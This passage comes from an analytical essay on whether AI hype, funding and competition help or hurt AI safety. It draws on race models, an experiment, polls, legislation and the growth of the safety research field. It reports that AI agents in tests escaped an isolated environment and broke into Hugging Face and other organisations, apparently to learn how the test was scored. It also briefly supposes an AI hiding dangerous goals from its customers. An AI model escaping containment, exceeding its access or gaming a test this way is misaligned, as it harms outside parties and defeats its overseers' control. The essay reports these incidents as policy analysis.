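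In their model, this effect reverses when the number of firms passes a critical point. Firms then keep racing even though each expects a net loss from succeeding, once it accounts for the chance of disaster. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well try to win. The economists don't claim to know whether the real industry is above or below the critical number.

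Gan's formula gives another way to separate money from rivalry. Only the ratio between the prize and the rest of a lab's value affects how hard it races. He starts with a prize worth three times what each lab would be worth without winning it. Three changes to those values have very different effects:

- If the prize triples, the labs spend 95% of their compute on capabilities research and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75% to 81%.
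- If the labs' other value triples, they spend about 8% and the chance falls to 49%.
- If both triple, nothing changes.

So investors' expectations matter. Their money may make losing look unbearable if they expect one company to dominate the economy, whereas each company has a business worth protecting if they expect several to be profitable. Anthropic's sales of $81 billion a year suggest that a lab can already earn a great deal without winning the race outright. But Gan assumed that the prize was half of the industry's value, and nobody has measured how the labs see the prize.

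Many of these models also leave out the most hopeful use of money, which is to fund additional safety work. Gan fixes the share of compute that goes to safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) fixes the rate at which developers learn to make AI safe, and names investment in safety research as a natural extension of its model. If hype brings in money for safety work that would not otherwise exist, models with these assumptions will make hype look worse than it is.

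### Can rivals hold each other back?

Rivals sometimes restrain themselves because each knows the others would respond if it raced ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the firms are level, "pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

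They found that the outcome depends on how great the danger is. If it is low, racing is the only stable outcome, since a firm that slows down gives up profit to avoid a small risk. If it is high, a firm prefers to slow down even if its rival never does. In between, both firms may race or both may slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do.

In their simplest case, where the rate of disaster is constant once capability exceeds safety, the middle range runs from (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to (1 − *g*)*α*. Here *α* is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, *β* is how fast that profit shrinks as its rival improves, and *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development. Suppose *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5. Pacing can then last if the disaster rate is at least 0.5, and racing stops being stable above 1. If a boom raises *α* to 3,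 the two limits become 1 and 1.5. At a disaster rate of 0.9, the firms could have paced before the boom but can only race after it. Money that sped up safety research would raise *g* and lower both limits.

Even a small incentive can make a firm race. In one example, the danger grows as capability gets further ahead of safety. If the leading firm slows down while its rival keeps racing, it ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced too. It therefore races, even though both firms would be better off if they both slowed down.

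Fudenberg and Koh also found that secrecy can end a truce, because a firm that can build better models for months before anyone finds out can gain a long lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that teams took more risks when they knew more. The findings differ because of what competitors can do with the information. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, so a team that learns a rival is close behind can only cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can answer a rival's sprint with their own, so the threat of being found out deters them from sprinting first. Fudenberg and Koh's model looks closer to the present industry, where labs release new models every few months, though they still keep their best ones private for a while.

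Gan goes further and considers labs that publish every discovery immediately. No lab could get ahead of the others, so they would all slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule. In practice, openness would slow labs less, because they publish late, keep some work private, and can't stop foreign competitors from reading what they release.

### What people did in an experimental race

These models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, from 172 pairs.

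Each player ran an imaginary technology company against one rival. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. Whoever was further ahead then won 100 points, worth £2. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, and the risk rose with the share of unsafe choices. The risk for a player who always chose unsafe was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

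Players facing the 90% risk were no more careful than those facing 60%, though Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted they would be. Both groups chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64% of the time. The researchers' other main prediction, that players' willingness to gamble in a separate task would affect their choices, also failed.

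The result in the paper's title came from exploring the data afterwards, and it is fragile. In one analysis, when both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third (*p* = 0.048). When the researchers left each player's first-round choice out of the analysis, the effect shrank and could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.113). In simpler analyses that didn't separate cases by what the players had just done, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe.

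Players responded more clearly to their rival's previous move. In the main analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after the rival had made one. But the researchers had planned in advance to use a different type of analysis, which allows for lasting differences between pairs. In that analysis, the odds rose by only a third, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

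This weakly supports the idea that haste spreads from one competitor to another. The experiment can't show whether more money or more competitors cause haste, because every player had one rival and played for the same prize. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk. A manager whose decisions could harm millions of people might be more careful than someone playing for £2, or less careful because they have so much more to win.

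### What happened when rivals appeared?

Google's response to ChatGPT is the best-known example of a company hurrying because of a competitor. Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had let only limited groups try it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and that December the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" in response. In the following months the newspaper described Google's plans to review AI products faster and to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept in releasing them. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023.

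Google had been far richer than OpenAI for years without rushing out a chatbot, so a lack of money can't have held it back. It changed course when OpenAI showed how much the public wanted one. This suggests that competition was the immediate cause, although OpenAI could only become a serious rival because investors, chiefly Microsoft, had paid for its compute. Google's haste in releasing a flawed chatbot also doesn't prove that it would be as hasty with an AI that could escape human control, where neglecting safety would be much more serious.

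Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is closer to the danger in the race models. The company had promised in 2023 to pause developing more powerful AI models if its safety measures fell behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that promise, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading team in Armstrong's model behaves similarly, taking as much care as its lead allows.

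Anthropic dropped the pledge in the same month that investors valued it at $380 billion. The money didn't make the company feel able to wait for its rivals. It might have dropped the pledge sooner if it had been poorer, or a smaller boom might have left it with fewer rivals to worry about. Dropping the pledge also didn't rule out slowing down, since later that year Anthropic delayed part of its training by at least six weeks.

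On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia made joint promises by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

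In Gan's model, the accord therefore doesn't change the labs' reasons for racing. Audits could still reduce the danger by getting labs to do more safety work. When he raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. But the labs give up some of the extra safety by going faster, spending 75% of their compute on capabilities research instead of 50%. With the same safety work and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. Gan has no data on how well the auditors will do their job.

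A common rule on speed would be harder to agree on. Companies that jointly decide to slow down may break competition law, and critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh fear that government limits would mainly protect the profits of established firms. A purely American rule would not bind Chinese developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials in a contest between countries might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind would be worse.

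### A race to the top?

Competition can also make companies more careful. Anthropic uses the phrase "race to the top" for the hope that a lab with good safety practices will pressure others to match them. There are some signs of this. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In September 2026, when Amodei called on the industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

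Some theory also supports the hope. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can convincingly commit to caution leads its rivals to slow down too, and all of them may benefit. Gan is less optimistic. When one of the three labs in his model adopts the common rule's very slow pace, the other two cut research only from 50% to 35% of their compute. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which achieves about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would bring. Small acts of restraint have no effect on rivals in his baseline, and could even make them speed up if the prize were less valuable.

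The practices that have spread so far were also fairly easy to copy. A lab can publish a safety framework without delaying a model. But Anthropic's pledge to pause could have delayed its models by months, and Anthropic withdrew it.

Customers may do more than promises to keep labs careful. A company that lets an AI agent handle its accounts will pay for one that makes fewer mistakes, and will leave if the agent deletes its files. Investors also care about mistakes. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in value in a day after a demonstration of Bard included a false claim about a space telescope. Serving customers also takes compute that a lab could otherwise use for capabilities research. Gan doesn't include customer revenue among the labs' goals, so he may overstate how hard they would race.

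But customers can only punish faults they notice. An AI that did its work perfectly while hiding dangerous goals would satisfy them. Customers also want more capable models, so a lab that spends six months investigating a subtle danger may lose customers to a competitor that didn't look for it.

The best argument for more money is that it could go mainly to the most careful lab. In Armstrong's model with public information, a leading team takes more precautions as its lead grows, so investors could make the race safer by backing a careful leader and more dangerous by backing the team in second place. In practice, investors often back both. Google, for example, owns a stake in Anthropic and trains models that compete with Anthropic's. American labs are only months apart, so funding would have to favour one of them far more than it has so far to give that lab much time for safety work.

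## Does hype help the public and governments understand the risks?

Some people who worry about AI still welcome the attention it gets, because they think people rarely prepare for a danger they haven't seen. A minister who has only read about AI in a briefing paper may give it low priority, but she may start to ask what the next version could do after watching a chatbot write her speech. If labs had hidden their systems until they were far more powerful, the public would have had no warning and governments would have had no laws ready. So publicity may leave people less time to prepare but lead them to use that time better.

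For hype to help, people have to learn what the risks are, and their concern has to lead to rules. Karnofsky set a high standard for understanding in Cold Takes, where he wrote that people should be able to defend a reasonable position in a detailed back-and-forth, not just nod along to "AI safety is important." Polls don't measure whether people can do this, but they show how much people have heard about AI, what worries them and which rules they would support.

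### Hearing about AI and worrying about it

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures up to 2025, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives the latest.

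| Survey | More concerned than excited | Had heard or read a lot about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – |
| December 2022 | 38% | 26% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 33% |
| 2024 | 51% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% |
| June 2026 | 52% | – |

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the second survey measured opinion before most people had tried it. Concern then rose by 14 points in eight months. This fits the idea that people react to what they can see. But over the next two years, the share of people who had heard a lot about AI rose by 14 points, while concern stayed where it was.

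Even the jump in concern in 2023 didn't happen simply because more people had heard of AI. According to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, concern rose from 31% to 47% among people who had heard a lot about AI, and from 39% to 58% among people who had heard a little. If the only change had been people moving from the second group to the first, which was less worried both times, overall concern would have fallen slightly. Instead, both groups became more worried, probably because what they were hearing had changed. The surveys can't separate the effect of the new products from that of the warnings about them, because both appeared in the same months.

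Young adults are an exception to the levelling-off. Among Americans under 30, concern rose from 42% in August 2023 to 55% in June 2026. They also hear more about AI and use it more than older adults do. But in general, using AI doesn't seem to frighten people. A 2025 Gallup survey, reported in BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025), found the public split 49% to 49% on whether AI was just another useful technology or a threat to people and society. Among daily users of tools like ChatGPT, 71% called it just another technology, compared with 35% of people who never used them. This may be because experience reassured the users or because nervous people stayed away.

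### Which risks do people have in mind?

In June 2025, 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high. Kennedy and colleagues asked them to explain why in their own words. The most common reason, given by 27% of this group, was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships, for example by making people lazy. Another 18% mentioned false information, and 17%, or about a tenth of all adults, mentioned people's ability to control AI. Some of those who mentioned control may not have meant that AI could escape it. One man, for example, worried that society would be too slow to regulate AI. After two and a half years of publicity, few people volunteered loss of control, the danger that most concerns Karnofsky.

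By autumn 2026, many more people said they feared a catastrophe when a pollster asked about one directly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll two weeks later, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, found that only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Much of the gap comes from the wording. The 73% includes 35% who were "somewhat concerned", which people can be about a threat they think is unlikely. The 38% who were "very concerned" are close to the ABC figure.

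Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm or AI agents doing harm by themselves. 52% said humans and 33% said AI agents. That is reasonable, since people already use AI to commit crimes. But it means a worried public won't necessarily support measures to keep AI under control, because stopping criminals from misusing a model is a different task from making sure the model itself is safe.

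Support for regulation in general is very broad:

- In September 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly, in an AP-NORC poll reported in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).
- In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.
- In October, 66% wanted more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

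People agree less when they have to choose between specific options. Quinnipiac found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them only to slow down. In a December 2025 survey in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 28% of voters said the industry itself should oversee AI, 26% chose the states and 24% chose Congress. A politician who wants to regulate AI can count on general approval but is much less assured of support for any particular law.

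Attention to AI has made Americans wary of it without giving most of them a clear idea of how it might cause a catastrophe. They may not need one, since voters supported rules on aircraft safety without understanding metal fatigue. But shallow concern is easier to satisfy with a weak rule, and, as Karnofsky feared, it may fade once companies fix the visible problems.

### What did the Hugging Face break-in change?

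In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI later acknowledged that the system had accessed four other services. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, and Meta disclosed a similar case.

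These incidents had little visible effect on public opinion. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported a Quinnipiac poll from March, before any of the incidents became public, in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do them more harm than good in daily life. At the end of September the figure was 53%. The March figure was already 11 points higher than in April 2025, so much of the rise came before the incidents were public. But the question asks about daily life, and most people don't use Hugging Face, so it could miss a real increase in fear of AI escaping control.

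Politicians reacted more visibly. In September a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders to fast-track AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence. Sanders's office said the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta made the law necessary. The labs' leaders were calling for a slowdown in the same weeks, so the break-in probably wasn't the only cause.

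Governments had also acted on AI before any such incident. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, although lawmakers worked out its rules for the most capable general-purpose models afterwards. In autumn 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Britain held the first international summit on AI safety. No AI disaster had preceded either step, so the most likely explanation is that year's excitement and alarm about AI.

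Those gains were fragile in the United States. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In June 2026, a month before the break-in, he set up a voluntary process for labs to share new models with the government before release. The proposals that followed the break-in were much stricter, but they may not become law.

The break-in partly supports the argument that people prepare for what they have seen. It gave legislators a specific failure to cite, which three years of impressive chatbots had not. But politicians learned of the danger because Hugging Face and OpenAI reported it, which required no advertising. A law requiring labs to disclose serious incidents would give governments the same information without the excitement that attracts investors.

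### The bill to ban superintelligence

The Sanders-Casar bill goes further than most safety proposals. Its one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system counts if it can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of mental tasks, or if somebody could easily modify it to do so. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system. Companies that broke the law would face dissolution, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

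The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. The department would then monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities, such as bypassing shutdown commands, and supervise their removal. In effect, this would put every developer in the United States under a common rule, which is the kind of measure race models support.

The summary's definition covers AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities, while the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that exceeds them. A lab might reach the first limit years before the second, so it would need to know in advance which one could lead to prison for its engineers.

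Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among those who endorsed the bill. But the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

### Does fear of AI make people want to build it first?

Most Americans haven't drawn the conclusion Karnofsky feared, that their own side must build powerful AI first. When Fox News asked voters to choose in December 2025, eight in ten preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while just under half said the same about competing with China.

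But in a September survey, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China and also wanted development to slow down. These views are compatible only if China slows down too, or if the United States is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead. The Fox question made people pick one, so its results don't show this conflict.

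Leaders of governments and companies fit Karnofsky's prediction better. Trump has resisted slowing AI because he fears China would gain an advantage. The Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December that "America must win the global AI competition". Amodei wants AI development to slow down but rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Both men's companies profit from AI, Huang's by selling chips and Amodei's by selling models, so both have a commercial reason to find the argument about a race with China convincing.

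They may still be right. If a Chinese lab were a few months behind and took fewer precautions, an American pause might change who caused an accident without preventing it. Hype is also hard to blame for this reasoning, since American officials would probably have treated AI as a contest with China anyway. But it may have strengthened their view by persuading them that the prize was enormous.

Sanders answers that the two countries could negotiate, as Reagan and Gorbachev did over nuclear weapons. His bill would make international agreements official American policy and use export controls to hold back other countries. The comparison helps show that rivals can agree to limits, but inspectors can count missiles more easily than check what a data centre is training.

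Karnofsky thought the most useful warning was that AI could harm the people who build it, because this gives nobody a reason to hurry. The break-in at Hugging Face was such a warning, because even OpenAI, an American company with large resources, failed to keep its agents from escaping its own test. This may be why the incident led to more calls for a ban than for a faster national programme.

### Are the warnings a form of marketing?

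Critics have long suspected that talk of catastrophe is a way to sell AI. In 2023, soon after Elon Musk and other technology figures signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* argued that the technology industry often uses huge claims to attract attention and credulous investors. According to the article, Musk and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried kept their names in the press and looked like prophets by predicting an apocalypse, though it granted that both men might believe what they said.

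Krueger answers such charges by saying that the fears are older than the companies. The dates confirm this. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, whose members worried about dangerous AI, and in 2013 Armstrong and colleagues published their model of an AI race. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

Krueger said in the same testimony, published by openparliament.ca, that he thinks executives repeat the warnings because they can see themselves getting close to something that scares them and want somebody to defuse the race. In his view, they carry on because they assume someone else would build it if they stopped, and because they want to make a lot of money. He thinks they are wrong to believe that nobody can stop the race, since governments could restrict access to large numbers of chips. If he is right, the executives are sincere, though their warnings may still attract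 investors.

The warnings have failed to win over the public. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But a lab raising money needs to persuade investors much more than it needs to persuade the public, and Anthropic's record share sale came after months of alarming statements by its chief executive.

A more damaging version of the charge is that stories about extinction distract people from harms AI is already doing, such as discrimination by biased systems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three survey experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, using news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or stressed its benefits. Participants were more worried about present harms than about catastrophe to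 begin with, and the catastrophe headlines made them more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms.

The October ABC poll supports the same conclusion. After months of warnings about extinction, far more Americans saw a high risk of hacking (73%), lost jobs (65%) and greater inequality (54%) than of human extinction. Neither study rules out distraction in newspapers or committees, which have limited space and time and so can't attend to two risks as easily as individuals can.

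### Data centres on the ballot

In November 2026, Democrats won control of Congress after a campaign in which AI became a major subject, mostly because of data centres. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, according to the Associated Press's *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026). Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that voters backed measures to halt construction by large margins where these were on the ballot. It also cites an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor.

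Those figures probably overstate the effect, because voters often say an issue matters when a pollster names it. The economy, high prices and corruption ranked higher. Data centres became part of the argument about prices because people blamed them for rising electricity bills, and ranchers in Texas worried about their water supply.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) argued that politicians who favoured AI were the most likely to lose. Newsweek had rated every member of Congress on AI policy, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "boosters". But that share needs to be compared with the share among Republicans who kept their seats. If about seven in eight of them were boosters too, supporting AI made no difference. Republicans in Congress leaned towards data centres on average, and it was a bad year for Republicans generally.

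Candidates' behaviour is better evidence that they feared the issue. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced a halt to new data centre permits, but still lost. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley first opposed a moratorium on data centres, then supported one under pressure from his Republican opponent, and won.

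Few of these campaigns were about AI escaping human control. General distrust of AI probably played a part, since CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good also opposed data centres near their homes. But a voter who objects to noise and water use may be satisfied if the company builds its data centre in another state, which would not make the AI safer.

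Even so, the vote could slow AI down. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks opposition to data centres, found that 32 of the 34 winning governors supported tighter rules and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. Analysts told CBS News that the Democratic victories would probably slow construction (*Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*, 2026). Since AI progress depends heavily on growth in computing power, people worried about their electricity bills may delay powerful AI more than people worried about extinction do. The delay would be small if companies build elsewhere, including abroad.

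### The industry's money and the missing law

The boom has also given AI companies and their owners a lot of money to spend on politics. Birnbaum reported that billionaires such as the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put tens of millions of dollars into electing candidates friendly to AI and lobbying for light regulation. But Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that political groups funded to support AI struggled to turn their spending into victories in November. Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, received $4.5 million of AI money and lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

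Lobbying may work better than campaigning because fewer voters watch it. On 30 November Amodei published an outline for a federal AI law. According to Common Dreams, it included risk assessments before training, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with many of the proposals but noted that Anthropic had so far backed only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block models only if they posed a risk of imminent catastrophic harm.

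Other critics thought the outline itself was too weak. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project argued that nobody knows how to test reliably for a model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval could let labs continue much as before with the government's endorsement. Casar repeated his call for a ban.

At the start of December 2026, the United States had no federal law that limited how fast or how dangerously a lab could develop AI. It had Trump's testing process and the White House Accord, both voluntary. The European Union and some US states, including California, had binding rules, and California's governor had ordered faster implementation of a law on independent oversight of AI companies. Public attention helped to produce some of these measures, but four years of it had not been enough to produce such a federal law. The new Congress will be more willing to regulate AI, though Trump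 can veto its bills and voters care most about data centres. Bullock suggested that someone draft the strong law Amodei described, so that Anthropic would have to say publicly whether it supported the bill.

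## Does the boom recruit people to safety work or to building AI faster?

Excitement about AI attracts people as well as money. Some students impressed by a chatbot may decide to work on AI safety, while others join frontier labs to build the next model. The new safety researchers could make up for some of the preparation time the boom takes away, depending on how many people choose each path and how soon the newcomers become useful.

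### How many people work on safety?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy. McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated each one's staff numbers from its website.

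Commenters thought McAleese's count of safety researchers was too low in some places and too high in others. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said the center had about 18 technical safety staff, not the 10 McAleese counted, and that the list missed Chinese groups and many academics. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people counted there worked on the risks of transformative AI.

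The growth may be exaggerated too. McAleese's count of people working in policy and advocacy rose fivefold in three years, but about 60% of the people in the later count work for organisations that already existed in 2022. Unless those organisations roughly tripled in size, his first count missed people.

A model based on his 2022 data predicted 484 technical researchers by 2025, but he counted 604, about 25% more. As a rough estimate, then, the boom may have added around 120 technical researchers, or fewer if his older data was incomplete. About 135 of the 1,100 people work for government bodies in Britain, the European Union and the United States that opened in 2023 or 2024, which is a clearer sign that public attention created safety jobs.

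### Staff, applicants and money

The labs don't publish how many of their employees do capabilities research, so outsiders have to use total staff counts. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023. By July 2026, LinkedIn listed 10,473, according to figures by Andrew Trask quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Trask's total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind was 26,259. That total includes salespeople, lawyers and safety researchers, and LinkedIn profiles can be out of date. But McAleese found only 85 technical safety researchers at the same three labs in 2025, so even if that count missed many, they would be a small minority of staff.

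Many more people want to do safety research than get the chance. MATS is a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, after removing duplicates, and 126 offers. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports that the programme took 60 people in summer 2023. Longterm Wiki, a secondhand source, gives 461 applicants for that summer.

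| | Earlier | Later | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff | 300 (2022) | 600 (2025) | 26% |
| Safety policy and advocacy staff | 100 (2022) | 500 (2025) | 71% |
| MATS applicants | 461 (2023) | 2,203 (2026) | 68% |
| MATS fellows or offers | 60 (2023) | 126 (2026) | 28% |
| All OpenAI staff | 770 (2023) | 10,473 (2026) | about 165% |

Ryan Kidd of MATS describes the same bottleneck in *AI safety undervalues founders*. Applications to be a fellow were growing 1.8-fold a year and applications to be a mentor 2.2-fold, but the number of researchers working in the field was growing only 1.25-fold. Kidd admits that the essay has less evidence than he would like, and as a founder he has an interest in its conclusion. If he is right, more publicity will mostly add applicants until someone starts organisations that can hire them.

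Charities spent about $110–130 million on AI safety in 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, another secondhand source. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on compute every two or three days. The charity figure covers only one year, so it can't show whether funding rose with the boom, and it leaves out what labs and governments spend on safety.

The boom could pay for far more safety work in future. If one Anthropic co-founder with a stake worth some $6.8 billion donates the promised 80%, that would be about 45 times what charities spent on AI safety in 2024. But the founders haven't promised to give it all to safety work, and charities can't hire more experienced researchers than the field has trained so far.

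### What publicity and pay do to careers

Advertising a safety programme is weaker publicity than a product that millions of people use. In 2023 MATS tried a Twitter post and a mention on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. While applications were still open, *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* reported that these had not brought a massive influx of applicants. The later rise in applications probably came more from general interest in AI, which also leads people to join the labs.

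High pay then draws people to the labs. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had a reason to make his rival look desperate, but few charities or universities could match even a hundredth of that. High pay can also bring people into safety work, because labs hire safety researchers too, and some of them might otherwise have worked in finance. But it can leave outside groups without the senior people they need to train beginners, and it gives safety researchers inside a lab a reason to agree when a capabilities team asks for help.

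Most MATS fellows seem committed to reducing AI risk at the start. In the winter of 2023–24, mentors rated 85% of them at 6 or more out of 10 for this commitment, where 5 meant someone who might switch focus if the work became too inconvenient. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* adds that well-meaning young researchers who join labs may find their values drifting, or find it hard to sound the alarm. The mentors' ratings don't measure whether the fellows' commitment lasts through years of earning a lab salary.

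### When do more researchers make up for less time?

Suppose 1,000 safety researchers have ten years before transformative AI arrives. They can do 10,000 person-years of work. If a boom triples their number but halves the time, they can do 3,000 × 5 = 15,000 person-years. If it instead cuts the time to a quarter, the 3,000 researchers can do only 3,000 × 2.5 = 7,500.

As in the earlier calculation, if a boom multiplies the number of safety researchers by *m* and divides the time they have by *k*, total research time rises only if *m* is greater than *k*. Even if the boom enlarged technical safety research by 25%, it reduced the total if it also shortened the time by more than a fifth, or two years out of ten. A one-off doubling of spending on training shortens the time by only about five months, so the total would still rise. Years of sustained spending can shorten it much more. Whitfill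 and colleagues modelled a compute slowdown that delayed one milestone from 2029 to 2033. Counting from 2025, avoiding that slowdown halves the time, so the safety field would have to double to make up for it.

The rule can make the boom look better than it is because it assumes the field would otherwise have stayed the same size. McAleese found that technical safety staff grew by about 21% a year from 2010 to 2025. If 1,000 researchers keep growing at that rate, they do about 27,000 person-years of work in ten years. If a boom triples them to 3,000 at once but leaves only five years, they do about 23,000 at the same growth rate. Once growth is included, the boom does harm, because it removes the last five years, when the field would have been largest.

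Newcomers also need training. If each of the 2,000 recruits in the first example needs two years to become useful, the total with half the time falls from 15,000 to 11,000. With a quarter of the time, it falls from 7,500 to 3,500, because each recruit does only six months of useful work. Mentors also lose research time while training them.

Some safety work has to happen in order. A researcher can't test a repair until someone has found the fault, or check whether the repair still works in the next generation of models until those models exist. If a solution takes six such steps of a year each, five years won't be enough, however many people the field hires. Extra researchers can try several approaches at once, which makes it more likely that one works, but they can't make each step much shorter.

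The rule can also be too harsh, because a researcher with better tools does more in a year. If AI makes each researcher *p* times as productive, the condition becomes *m* × *p* > *k*. With three times the people and a quarter of the time, a productivity gain of just over a third would be enough.

### Can AI do the safety research?

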